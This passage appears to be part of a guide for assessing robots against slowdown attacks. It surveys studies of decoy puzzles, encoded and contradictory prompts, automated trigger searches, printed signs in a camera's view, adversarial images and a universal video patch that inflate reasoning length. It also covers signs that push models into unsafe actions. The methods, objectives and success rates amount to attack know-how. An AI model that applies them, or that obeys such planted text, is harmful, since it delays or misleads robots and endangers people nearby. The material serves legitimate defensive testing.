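None of the three ordinary safety filters that Kumar and colleagues tried flagged the decoys, because the puzzles are harmless. They also had GPT-4o remove irrelevant material from the documents before the reasoning model read them. This stopped the tailored decoys, but it also removed useful facts, and accuracy fell by about half. With the general decoys, the traces were still six times as long and none of the answers was correct, which suggests that the filter kept the puzzle and removed the document's content. Rewording the documents worked better, cutting the overhead to 1.5 times or less. On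 a robot, any such filter adds a model call, which uses up some of the slack.

Whether a decoy works depends on the model. In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added decoys to programming and mathematics problems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 treated the decoy as irrelevant and finished in 15 seconds instead of the usual 17. The decoy worked on the smaller o3-mini, whose time rose from 8 to 77 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. The open model QwQ-32B also wrote much more, but its accuracy on a harder programming test fell from 63 to 15 percent, a drop anyone would notice.

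Capable models can be slowed too. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-5's reasoning traces grew 20-fold on SQuAD. A puzzle is harder to dismiss in a document that the model needs for its answer, such as a robot's work orders or maps, than in a programming task, where it is plainly out of place.

### Requests that are laborious in themselves

A model can ignore a decoy and still do its job. Other attacks remove that option by building the extra work into the request.

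ExtendAttack replaces some of the characters in a request with numerical codes, which the model has to decode before it can understand the question. On HumanEval, the attack increased o3's output 2.8-fold, from 769 to 2,153 tokens, and its time 2.1-fold, from 17 to 36 seconds, while accuracy stayed at 97.6 percent. The attack needs a conspicuous note that explains the code. When Zhu and colleagues left the note out, Qwen3-32B mostly guessed the words from context, and its output was hardly longer than normal. An attacker could not hide this in a spoken order but could put it in a document that no person reads.

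Requests that make no sense can also prolong reasoning. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, from 2025, removed a necessary fact from each question.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens on questions with a missing premise as on complete ones. Models without a reasoning stage gave short answers that pointed out the gap. The reasoning models' output often identified the gap early too, but then repeatedly went back over the question and what the user might have meant. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) found a similar effect for questions with a false premise. When o3-mini's answers disputed the premise without being prompted to, they were 3.9 times as long as its answers to normal questions.

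*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a program that searches for such questions automatically. It splits mathematics problems into premises and a final question, then swaps, deletes and adds parts so that they no longer fit together. It keeps the versions that produce long reasoning traces with many signs of hesitation, and repeats the process. The search needed about 60 queries per model.

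The headline result of 26.1 times compares DeepSeek-R1's longest outputs on a set of competition problems, 467 and 12,206 tokens; comparing average lengths gives 24.8 times. Increases were much smaller for other combinations of model and problem set. o3 wrote 3.9 times as much on the same problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only 1.3 times as much on a set of simpler ones. Questions found with a small open model also lengthened the outputs of the four larger models, with average increases of 2.3 to 8.1 times on the simpler problems.

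This kind of input is worth testing even if nobody wants to attack the robot, because it can also arise by accident. Work orders contradict each other and maps go out of date. Someone might mistakenly order the robot to fetch a part from a shelf that no longer exists, and that order has the same structure as these questions. Because there is no correct answer, the robot should ask for clarification, and the test measures how long it takes to do so.

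In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that take very long to solve. It learned from a predictor that estimates the length of a reasoning trace without generating it, so finding such puzzles takes much less computation. In the strongest setting, ten models wrote 18,759 tokens per puzzle on average. The two models without a reasoning stage wrote far fewer, 4,148 and 2,688. The puzzles also evaded most of the detectors tested.

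In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a program that searches for 20-token prompts by trial and error, rather than using puzzles. The program observes only the length of the model's output. For four of the eight models, it needed no more than about 10,000 tokens of trial output to find a prompt that made the model's output reach the test's limit of 4,096 tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues note that such prompts are hard for people to read, so a person checking the text might become suspicious.

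ThinkTrap's prompts transferred poorly, with prompts made for one Llama model producing fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models. They worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 data, even when the underlying model was different. An assessor should therefore find out what data the robot's model learned its reasoning from, as well as its model family.

### Output length, prompt length and delay

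Liu and colleagues report an amplification of 286.7 times, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the prompt (about 17,100 tokens from a prompt of 60). This number matters to a company that charges a flat fee and wants to know how much work a short message can cause. It is far larger than the figures above, but it is not a slowdown ratio because it does not compare the result with that of a clean input.

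The paper's own comparisons show that amplification would be a misleading measure for a robot. Ordinary problems from a 2024 mathematics competition have an amplification of 97, though they are not attacks. An older attack called AutoDoS scores only 2.2 because its prompts are very long, yet it produced 11,585 tokens, almost as many as the competition problems. The ReasoningBomb puzzles produced six to seven times as many tokens as everyday questions.

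Even a proper ratio depends heavily on the clean input. The time an attack adds is usually more useful, because the assessor can compare it directly with the slack. The last column of this table converts the extra tokens into seconds at Alpamayo 1.5's speed of 56.4 tokens per second. The models in these tests run at other speeds, so the column puts the results on one scale but does not show the actual delays.

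| Source | Test | Clean tokens | Tokens under attack | Ratio | Added time at 56.4 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | o1, SQuAD, general decoy | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 129 s |
| Kumar and colleagues | o1, FreshQA, tailored decoy | 751 | 5,850 | 7.8 | 90 s |
| Zhu and colleagues | o3, HumanEval, encoded characters | 769 | 2,153 | 2.8 | 25 s |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, competition problems, inconsistent premises | 355 | 8,817 | 24.8 | 150 s |
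| Liu and colleagues | average of ten models, short puzzles | 2,713 | 18,759 | 6.9 | 285 s |

The clean value in the last row is an average over unrelated everyday questions, so that ratio is rougher than the others. The table omits ThinkTrap because its results have no matching clean input. The short puzzles add the most time despite having the second-lowest ratio, so a higher ratio does not always mean a longer delay. Even the weakest attack in the table adds about ten times the 2.4 seconds of slack that the car on an open street had.

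ExtendAttack also reports a longer delay where the relative slowdown was smaller. Under attack, o3 took 2.1 times as long on HumanEval, which added 19 seconds, and 1.2 times as long on the 2024 competition problems, which added 74 seconds.

### Delay through a shared server

ThinkTrap's best-known figure, a hundredfold increase in latency, is for a server under load, not for a single decision. Li and colleagues sent attack prompts to their own server at a few requests per minute, well within the limits of commercial services, and all users' requests slowed down. In a smaller set-up with four consumer graphics cards, each prompt caused about four minutes of computation and ten arrived every minute, adding 40 minutes of work each minute if the server handled them one at a time. After about 80 prompts, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed.

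Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles requests in order of arrival. When one request in ten was an attack, the attacks took up 64 percent of the computing time and the server completed half as many ordinary requests per minute.

A robot whose model runs in the cloud could suffer this delay without receiving a strange input itself, and limiting the length of its own traces would not prevent it. On the four-card server, a limit of 1,024 tokens on every request made almost no difference, and only a limit of 128 kept the service stable. Li and colleagues had more success with a scheduler that pauses each request after a fixed number of tokens and lets others go first, though several attackers at once could still cause long queues. Running the model on the robot or on a server reserved for the robots avoids the problem.

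### From chat models to robots

All these experiments used general-purpose language models, nearly always with text alone, and none involved a robot. The results on server load and subscription costs concern online services. The longer reasoning traces are more relevant to robots, but they delay a robot's movements only if several conditions hold.

To delay a robot, the text has to reach the model that the robot is waiting for. Some robots use one model for conversation and another for driving or grasping, so a puzzle that slows the first may not slow the second. The model also has to be able to write a long reasoning trace. None of these studies tested whether a puzzle could make a driving model such as Alpamayo 1.5 depart from its short template. A general-purpose reasoning model used as a planner is much more like the models in the experiments.

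The risk also depends on when the robot reads the text. A robot that reads a work order before it sets off does its extra reasoning while parked, which is a nuisance but rarely dangerous. The risk is greater if the software keeps the document in the model's input for the rest of the job, because the model might then reason about the puzzle again at every decision. The experiments measured single answers, so how often this happens is unknown.

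An assessor can check much of this without any attack text. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, responses to competition problems averaged 11,926 tokens, almost two thirds as many as responses to the purpose-built puzzles. An assessor can therefore put an ordinary exam problem in a work order to see whether the robot's model takes on irrelevant tasks, and use a pair of contradictory orders to see how it handles requests that make no sense. Each test input needs a control with harmless text of the same length, so that the assessor can separate reading time from reasoning time. The log should record the number of tokens, the time in seconds, the chosen action and whether the model reached a decision.

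Clean inputs need at least as many repeat runs as suspicious ones. Liu and colleagues ran every prompt three times. The runs typically varied by about 16 percent in either direction for their strongest puzzles, but by about 50 percent for simple factual questions. A slowdown ratio based on one clean run could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

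## Testing with printed signs in the camera's view

An attacker can use a printed sign against even a robot with a fixed prompt and no access to outside documents, and needs only a printer and a place to put the sign along the robot's route. Many models are susceptible to text in a scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading words in the image lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average.

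That benchmark counted wrong answers, whereas Han and colleagues looked for readable text that delays the answer. Their experiments are the main evidence that a sign can cause such a delay.

### The attacker's access

Han and colleagues assume an attacker who can put a printed sign, a poster or a screen in the camera's view and choose its wording, size, contrast and position. The attacker cannot alter the rest of the scene, break into the robot's software, see the model's parameters or read the developer's prompt.

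They assume the attacker can show signs to the robot and time its reactions, but their search for triggers did not rely on this. They ran the search on one model, then tested the finished triggers unchanged on two others. An attacker who could test signs on the actual robot might therefore do better than the results for those two models suggest.

### How the search works

Most text in a scene has no effect on latency, so trying random sentences would waste nearly all the computing time. The first stage narrows the search to five kinds of text:

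- calculations with quantities
- requests to design an algorithm or a plan
- moral dilemmas
- encouragement to think carefully
- piled-up rules about the form of the answer

A language model wrote many short texts of these kinds, and software added each one to a road image. Gemma3, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google, then gave a driving decision for the image with and without the text. Each text's score was the number of tokens in the answer with the text divided by the number in the answer without it. Han and colleagues also compared how the longest and shortest answers began, and weighted each word by how much more often it appeared at the start of the long ones.

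The second stage was an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates, recombines their parts and makes small random changes. A language model first split the strongest texts into parts by function, such as the situation, the conflict or the final request for a decision. The search then swapped parts with the same function, so most of the new texts still read as sentences. The third stage tested the best four texts on unseen images and other models.

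In the second stage, the better a trigger works, the longer it takes to test. Full answers to the strong candidates took tens of seconds, and some took more than 80 seconds. Han and colleagues therefore generated only the first 32 tokens of most answers, which took about three seconds, and scored them by adding up the weights of the words they contained. They generated full answers only for the few highest-scoring candidates.

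### Why the first 32 tokens are informative

The shortcut works because the start of an answer tends to set out what the rest will contain. An answer that begins with a plan for an analysis, some code and a discussion of ethics will probably include all three, whereas one that begins with the vehicle's next action is nearly finished.

Across 3,000 full runs, the score from the first 32 tokens had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured latency, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. This figure probably overstates how well the shortcut works, because half of the runs came from the highest-scoring candidates and half from the lowest. Leaving out the middle, where candidates are hardest to rank, tends to raise the correlation. The word weights and the latencies both came from Gemma3, so the same words may be less informative for a model that starts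 its reasoning differently.

The search can tolerate these weaknesses because it only has to discard poor candidates with little computation. Anyone who builds an early-warning monitor on the same finding would have to calibrate it on the robot's own model.

### Results on 3,000 road images

For the main test, Han and colleagues used 3,000 road images that were not part of the search. They tested Gemma3 again, along with Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, two smaller models from other developers that write a reasoning trace before they answer. They ran each model on each image three times without added text and three times with each of the four triggers, then took the median time of each set of three.

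| Model | Part in the search | Slowdown ratio for the four triggers | 95th percentile of added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | none | 1.15 to 2.24 | 29.5 s |
| Qwen3-VL | none | 1.81 to 3.11 | 69.5 s |
| Gemma3 | the search ran on it | 2.25 to 6.96 | 36.7 s |

The highest ratio, 6.96, comes from the model on which Han and colleagues developed the triggers. They treat it as an upper bound, and Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* calls it a best case for the attacker. The range from the other two models, 1.15 to 3.11, is a better guide for a robot whose model the attacker has never tried.

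The last column gives the delay that one attacked decision in twenty exceeded. Many of the other attacked decisions had only a small delay, and the same trigger's effect varied widely between images. Qwen3-VL had the longest delays in this column even though its highest ratio was less than half of Gemma3's, so ranking the models by ratio would underestimate the risk to a robot that uses Qwen3-VL. All three delays are at least nine times the 3.2 seconds that the car on an open street had for its whole decision.

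The most effective trigger differed between models. The third trigger produced the 6.96 on Gemma3 but was comparatively weak on Kimi-VL. A tester who sees no delay with one text has therefore learned little about whether other texts would cause one.

### How conflicting demands prolong reasoning

Han and colleagues compared their first trigger with other texts on a set of 100 images. The other texts included four decoys by Kumar and colleagues and four prompts from ThinkTrap, all eight of which were made for text-only models.

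| Text in the image | Kimi-VL | Qwen3-VL | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated paragraph | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Request to reason step by step | 1.32 | 1.36 | 3.52 |
| Strongest text from the first stage | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.23 |
| Recombined trigger | 4.54 | 3.52 | 16.75 |
| Decoys by Kumar and colleagues | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1.02 to 1.12 | 2.42 to 3.84 |
| ThinkTrap prompts | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.02 to 1.03 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

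The unrelated paragraph, about as long as a trigger, had almost no effect, so the delay does not come from reading more words. A plain request to reason step by step had a modest effect on the two reasoning models. The strongest text from the first stage, a moral dilemma, more than doubled latency on all three models, and the recombined trigger increased it further.

One image shows where the time goes. Han and colleagues give the length and latency of the answers to four of these texts:

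| Text in the image | Tokens | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated paragraph | 115 | 8.2 s |
| Request to reason step by step | 177 | 12.4 s |
| Strongest text from the first stage | 392 | 26.8 s |
| Recombined trigger | 714 | 47.7 s |

These measurements fit the latency formula closely, with about 0.6 seconds of fixed time and a writing speed of about 15 tokens per second. Between the first row and the last, the answer grew by 599 tokens and the latency by 39.5 seconds, essentially all of it due to the extra writing.

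The answers suggest why they grew longer. With the unrelated paragraph, the model described the scene and told the vehicle to continue. When asked to reason step by step, it gave a longer answer but still moved steadily from the scene to a decision. The recombined trigger described an emergency that was not in the image. The model took up the emergency, noted that the image did not show it, returned to the question of what the vehicle should do, and then repeated the cycle. Han and colleagues attribute the delay to this conflict between the image and the text, made worse by demands for code and for an explanation before the decision. Their explanation fits the ratios, but they describe this self-correction for only one image and do not count how often it occurred in the others.

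If a vehicle has 60 metres of clear view, brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 8.2 seconds to decide, it can travel at up to 6.8 m/s (about 25 km/h) and still stop in time. If it needs 47.7 seconds, the limit falls to about 1.3 m/s, which is walking pace. Even 8.2 seconds is too slow for ordinary city driving.

The moral dilemma also changed the decision on this image. The model chose to swerve when given the dilemma, but to continue when given the unrelated paragraph or the step-by-step request. So a sign meant to delay a robot may also mislead it. Han and colleagues do not report how often the decision changed.

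Gemma3 probably responds to the signs partly for a different reason than the other models. It was the only model on which the step-by-step request had more effect than the moral dilemma, and the only one that Kumar and colleagues' decoys slowed noticeably. Gemma3 has no separate reasoning stage, so at least some of the extra text is a longer answer that follows the sign's instruction. A limit on the reasoning trace alone would not restrict that text, so an assessor should count every token the model writes before the robot can act.

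The results for the older text attacks do not show that decoys are harmless on signs, because Han and colleagues tuned their own triggers on road scenes but copied the older attacks' wording onto the images unchanged. Kumar and colleagues had already lengthened a model's reasoning with altered pictures. Han and colleagues added readable text, a driving decision and a search designed for the two together.

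### The printed sign

To check that the effect still occurs with a real camera, Han and colleagues printed a trigger styled as a regulatory notice, in black on white A3 paper. They stood it in an office under ceiling lights, 1.92 metres from a camera on a small robotic vehicle.

| Model | Latency ratio | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 4.74 | 4.85 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.06 | 2.71 |
| Gemma3 | 2.03 | 2.08 |

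All three models slowed down when an ordinary camera viewed printed signs under ordinary lighting, so the attack does not depend on editing the image file. The test shows little else. Help Net Security points out that the robot never moved. Each number is the median of three runs in one scene, and Han and colleagues give no times in seconds, so readers cannot compare the delays with a deadline. The models were also answering a question about driving while the camera showed an office.

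The models also ranked differently in this test. Gemma3, which had the highest ratio in the main test, had the lowest here. Han and colleagues suggest that Kimi-VL is more susceptible because it is built for extended reasoning, but the version of Qwen3-VL they tested is also built for extended reasoning, and its ratio was less than half of Kimi-VL's. Because the test used only one scene, ordinary variation between images could explain the new ranking equally well.

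How much of the sign the models could read is also uncertain. Han and colleagues do not say which trigger they printed, but each of the four is about 70 words long. The camera's images were 640 by 480 pixels. If its field of view was about 60 degrees, which would be ordinary for such a camera, the sheet filled about 3 percent of the image and each letter was only a few pixels across, so the models may have responded to fragments of the text.

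Size also limits the attack on roads. To look as large at 10 metres as the A3 sheet did at 1.92 metres, a sign would have to be about 2.2 metres along its longer side.

### Gaps in the reported results

The 16.75 on the 100-image set is hard to reconcile with the maximum of 6.96 on 3,000 images, especially because the 6.96 belongs to a different trigger. Han and colleagues calculated the two numbers differently, which may partly explain the gap. On the small set, they divided the average attacked latency by the average clean latency, so a few very long runs can greatly raise the result. In the main test, they first took the median of three runs for each image, which discards a single very long run. If a trigger caused a very long answer in one run out of five, the median would be long for only about one image in ten.

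They do not say how they chose the 100 images, so that choice may also have raised the ratio. The 6.96 is a better-supported estimate of the typical effect. But the median hides the rare long runs that are most likely to make a robot miss a deadline, which is a serious drawback in a safety assessment.

Han and colleagues write that the models had a fixed maximum output but don't give this **token limit**. They refer to an appendix for the settings, but it contains only the prompts. The limit matters because the first trigger made Gemma3 reach it during the search. When an answer stops at the limit, the token ratio depends on the limit as well as on the trigger. For example, if a clean answer has 60 tokens, the ratio cannot exceed 10 with a limit of 600, but could reach 20 with a limit of 1,200. It is also unclear how many attacked answers stopped at the limit before they reached a decision.

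The results also omit the success rates that Han and colleagues say they report, which are the shares of attacks that exceeded 1.5, 2, 5 and 10 times the clean latency. An average ratio can't replace them, because an average of 2 could mean that every decision takes twice as long, or that nine decisions in ten take the normal time and the tenth takes eleven times as long. A robot that can tolerate a doubling would be safe in the first case, but in the second it would be late on one decision in ten.

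All three are general-purpose models, and none controlled a vehicle. The experiments therefore do not show how a driving model with short, template-like reasoning traces would respond, or whether a moving robot would photograph the sign at the right moment.

### Signs that change the decision

Signs that make a robot choose the wrong action have been studied more thoroughly than signs that delay it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose short commands and an optimiser to choose among them and set the sign's colours. Their attacker needs to know the prompt that the developer gave the model, which the attacker in the slowdown experiments does not.

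In a test with a small robotic vehicle, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o decided to proceed in 4 percent of the images without a sign, 88 percent with a printed sign on the blocking vehicle, and 92.5 percent with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, an open model, the figures were 17, 54 and 42 percent, in the same order. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to go ahead.

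Burbano and colleagues also tested these signs in simulated flight, with a drone that had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs when that roof had a sign. Han and colleagues ran no such test for delay, since they measured each image on its own.

The wording of these signs mattered more than their appearance, but appearance still had a large effect. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5 percent of the time, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.75 percent. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, describes a case in which changing only the colours made a failed sign succeed. Ismail adds that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles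 yet.

The two kinds of sign also differ in how long their effect lasts. A robot that follows a misleading sign can correct itself at the next image without the sign. With a slowdown sign, a single image may be enough to start a long reasoning trace, and the robot then has to wait even if the sign leaves the camera's view, unless its software can interrupt the decision.

Developers could remove text from the image before it reaches the model, and two studies of misleading signs tested this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested a filter for smart glasses that finds text in the image, uses a language model to identify passages that look like malicious instructions, and blurs them. On the most susceptible model, it cut the success rate of attacks on navigation from 100 to 11.5 percent. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language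 Models*, found that masking all text gave the strongest protection but also removed signs the robot needed, while masking only selected keywords let more attacks through.

Neither study measured delay. A filter designed to detect false commands may let through a word problem or a moral dilemma, just as safety filters let through the decoys used by Kumar and colleagues.

### Designing a sign test

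Ling and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on which physical conditions matter. They drove a small camera-equipped vehicle past short printed commands and recorded how often the model's output contained the attacker's word. The table shows their results, averaged over six models.

| Condition | Easiest setting | Success | Hardest setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 m | 93% | 5 m | 23% |
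| Viewing angle | head-on | 92% | 60 degrees | 15% |
| Motion blur | smooth indoor floor | 92% | uneven grass | 41% |
| Lighting | day | 91% | night | 86% |
| Object carrying the text | paper bag | 92% | poster | 69% |

The attack was robust at viewing angles up to 20 degrees but usually failed at 60 degrees, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to viewing angle. Lighting made little difference, and Li and colleagues also found only moderate losses in dim light. An assessor with little time should therefore test distance, angle and motion first.

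These percentages measure how often a short command changed the output, so they cannot predict how much a long text delays a decision. Distance probably matters more for slowdown signs than for short commands. Fitting 70 words on a sheet instead of two makes the letters about a sixth as tall, so the camera has to come about six times as close to read them. A half-readable sign may still cause a delay, because a model may spend tokens working out the missing words. Test distances should range from the closest the robot passes to a wall or a sign up to the point where the delay disappears.

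**Viewing angle** includes rotation of the text. In simulations by Ling and colleagues, commands rotated by 45 degrees worked much less often, although volunteers still found them perfectly clear. A tester therefore has to check a sign's legibility with the robot's own camera and model, not by eye. The test should include a sign that faces the robot, one seen at an angle from a corridor wall, and one that hangs crooked.

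**Lighting** tests should cover the extremes of the robot's working day, including glare and the robot's own headlights if it has them. The studies compared day with night and bright rooms with dim ones, so they provide little evidence about the effect of reflections on a laminated sign.

**The model** strongly affects the success rate. In the smart-glasses study, misleading signs viewed from one metre away succeeded 7 percent of the time against a small Qwen model and 67 percent of the time against a large one from a later generation. A result for one version is weak evidence about the next, so the developer should repeat at least the easiest part of the test after every model update.

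**The prompt** needs to be varied separately, because Han and colleagues used only one. They asked for a single sentence, but the models still wrote hundreds of tokens, so asking for brevity is not a safeguard. Small details can also matter. In a small demonstration by Ling and colleagues, four models obeyed a command addressed to the name in their prompt but ignored the same command addressed to another name. A tester should try the robot's production prompt first, then a version stating that words in the scene are information, not instructions. Han and colleagues suggest that models that follow their prompts more strictly may resist the attack, but they did not test this.

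The easiest setting is the best place to start, with the robot parked, its motors disabled, and a well-lit sign close by and facing the camera. The tester needs four kinds of sheet:

- a blank one
- an unrelated paragraph
- a plain request to reason step by step
- several texts of the tester's own that combine competing demands

As in the document tests, the texts should be about equally long. If none of them causes a delay in the easiest setting, adding distance or blur is unlikely to produce one. If a text does cause a delay, the tester can change one condition at a time to find out when the delay disappears. The tester should record the same measurements as in the document tests, as well as whether the answer reached the token limit.

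Three runs per setting are too few to find rare long delays. Three independent runs have only a 14 percent chance of including at least one from the slowest 5 percent, while 59 runs have a 95 percent chance. At a minute per run, testing four sheets 59 times each takes about four hours per setting, so it makes sense to reserve the large samples for the easiest setting and for the conditions in which the robot has the least slack. The tester should move the sign or the robot slightly between runs, because the effect depends on the scene and repeated images of the same view would not show how it varies.

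**Motion** tests come last, on a closed course and with a separate emergency stop. They show whether the robot photographs the sign while the text is readable. Suppose the text is readable between 4 metres and 1 metre away, and the robot takes one image per decision. An indoor robot moving at 0.5 m/s spends six seconds in that range, so it takes about eight images if each decision lasts 0.7 seconds, but may take none if each lasts 8.2 seconds. A car at 13.9 m/s crosses the same three metres in about 0.2 seconds, so an attacker would need a much larger sign or a place where cars stop, such as a junction or a charging bay. The tester should save every image the model receives, with the time the camera took it. Without these images, the tester can't tell whether the model read the sign and ignored it or the camera never captured it legibly.

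## Testing with altered images, video and 3D scans

A printed sign delays a robot only if the model can read it, but an altered image can prolong the model's output without containing any words. The changes to the image can be too small for a person to notice. The extra text the model generates is usually rambling or repetition rather than reasoning, but the robot still has to wait for it.

### How altered pixels lengthen the output

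A model stops writing when it picks the end signal, so the most common method is to make the end signal less likely. An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal parameters, can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of every next token. The attacker's program changes the pixels slightly, runs the model again and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Its goal is to minimise

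**average end-signal probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N**

where N is the number of tokens in the answer, p₁ is the probability of the end signal at the first token, p₂ at the second, and so on. A limit on how far any pixel may change, often 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, keeps the image looking normal.

If the end signal had the same probability p at every step, which is a simplification, the average answer would be 1/p tokens long. Lowering p from 10 percent to 1 percent would then lengthen the average answer from 10 tokens to 100.

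This method has limits because each token depends on the ones before it. If the model writes its usual sentence, the end signal is still the likely next token when the sentence is complete. Attackers therefore also make the model's words less predictable or steer it into a loop of repeated text. Other attackers ignore the end signal and search for whatever image produces the longest answer.

### Verbose Images

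In 2022, an attack called NICGSlowDown suppressed the signal that ends a caption in small image-captioning models. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to large vision-language models. Its method lowered the end signal's probability, made each next token harder to predict, and made the model's internal states more varied. On the model BLIP-2, pursuing any one of these three goals alone produced answers of 104 to 140 tokens, and pursuing all three produced 227.

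They altered 1,000 photographs from each of two standard collections, MS-COCO and ImageNet, and had four models describe them, with a limit of 512 tokens. These are the MS-COCO results:

| Model | Clean tokens | Tokens under attack | Clean latency | Latency under attack | Slowdown ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 0.21 s | 5.13 s | 24 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 0.39 s | 7.97 s | 20 |
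| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 2.97 s | 6.15 s | 2.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 10.39 s | 67.14 s | 6.5 |

Across the four models combined, the answers were 7.87 times as long as normal on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet, but the increase varied widely between models. On MS-COCO, BLIP's answers were 32 times as long as usual and InstructBLIP's only 2.2 times. Random noise had almost no effect on MS-COCO, so the delay comes from the calculated pattern and not from poorer image quality.

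The effect also varied between images, with most answers either long or short. Some altered images failed to lengthen the answer, and others led the model to reply that it could not describe the picture. The long answers were often wrong. With BLIP, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the photograph rose from 11 to 80 percent, so a robot that used such an answer might act wrongly as well as late.

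Preparing one altered image for BLIP-2 took 442 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, more than 50 times the delay the image caused. The preparation time matters little for a photograph in a document, which an attacker can alter in advance. But a moving robot's camera hardly ever takes the same picture twice, and an attacker can't spend seven minutes on each frame.

### Later attacks on still images

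In *VLMInferSlow*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that does not need the model's parameters. Their program repeatedly adds random noise to an image, measures how the answer's length and the token probabilities change, and uses the results to estimate how to alter the pixels. Latency rose by 42 to 115 percent across four models and two image collections. The attack still needs the probability of each token, which a robot does not show to bystanders.

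The same experiments included ordinary image degradation as a control. JPEG compression alone lengthened BLIP's answers by 29 percent on MS-COCO and 36 percent on ImageNet. An assessor therefore needs to compare an altered image with a control image of similar quality, as well as with the original.

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, aimed directly for longer answers. Because the token count changes in whole steps, a program cannot use it directly to calculate pixel changes, so they first trained a language model by trial and error to write prompts that produce very long answers. Then they altered each image until the vision encoder turned it into vectors similar to those of the prompt. This second step requires the parameters of the vision encoder and of the module that connects it to the language model, but not those of the language model. A robot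 whose developer kept the vision encoder of a published model would be easier to attack this way.

With output limited to 1,024 tokens, three of the four models reached the limit on all 100 test images, and the fourth reached it on 99. BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL both wrote exactly 1,024 tokens under attack. The reported increases, 122-fold for BLIP-2 and 6.5-fold for Qwen2-VL, differ only because BLIP-2 normally writes 8 tokens and Qwen2-VL writes 158. At Alpamayo 1.5's writing speed, 1,024 tokens would take 18 seconds.

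A user would notice most of these rambling answers. In *Hidden Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the extra output. Their altered images let the model answer normally, then make it repeat a control token that chat software removes before displaying the text. The attack requires white-box access but works with questions the attacker has not seen. They prepared each image with 40 questions and tested it with 20 others.

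They also tested the two earlier attacks on the same newer models, with ten images and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The table shows average latency:

| Model | Clean image | VLMInferSlow | Verbose Images | Hidden Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.7 s | 5.5 s | 20.9 s | 49.4 s |
| MiMo-VL | 12.9 s | 20.2 s | 62.8 s | 73.2 s |
| Gemma3 (4 billion parameters) | 14.3 s | 20.6 s | 79.1 s | 100.0 s |

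These long delays required stronger changes to the image, up to 64 steps out of 255. When Zhang and colleagues allowed Hidden Tail only 8 steps, Qwen2.5-VL's answers averaged 164 tokens instead of 1,543, and none reached the limit.

A robot can avoid much of this delay if its software acts on the first complete decision instead of waiting for the end signal. On Qwen2.5-VL, the visible answer made up about 160 of the 1,543 tokens, so the wait would be roughly 5 seconds instead of 49.

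### One patch for every video frame

Altered still images work poorly on models that process video, because combining information from many frames dilutes small changes. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested Verbose Images and NICGSlowDown on three video models and found that they added at most about 0.2 seconds. Their own attack uses a universal patch, a small square that they calculate once and then paste into any video.

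To make the patch, the researchers placed the same square in the bottom-right corner of every frame in a set of training videos. A program then adjusted the square's pixels until the model began writing a fixed, repetitive text instead of its answer. The program gave extra weight to the first few tokens, because a model that has started the repetition tends to continue it. It also penalised an immediate "yes" or "no" and an early end signal. Making the patch requires white-box access to the model, but using it requires no further computation.

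BDD-X and D²-City are collections of driving videos. The test questions, such as whether a driver should take over the car, called for short answers, and the output limit was 512 tokens.

| Model | BDD-X, clean | BDD-X, patch | D²-City, clean | D²-City, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 1.12 s | 9.38 s | 0.70 s | 4.90 s |
| Qwen3-VL (4 billion parameters) | 0.16 s | 15.57 s | 0.73 s | 10.66 s |
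| Video-LLaVA | 0.38 s | 11.47 s | 0.38 s | 6.64 s |

The patch slowed Qwen3-VL by a factor of 97, adding 15.4 seconds to the 0.16 seconds the model normally takes to give a two-token answer. Tang and colleagues describe this increase in latency, the largest they found, as about 15-fold, but 15.4 is the number of seconds added, not the ratio. Every delay in the table exceeds the 3.2 seconds that the car on an open street had for its whole decision.

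A patch prepared on BDD-X also worked on D²-City, where LLaVA-NeXT-Video generated 487 tokens on average. With the same patch on general-interest videos, the model generated only 63. Tang and colleagues tested each patch on the model they had prepared it for, so these results don't show whether a patch would slow a robot that uses a different model.

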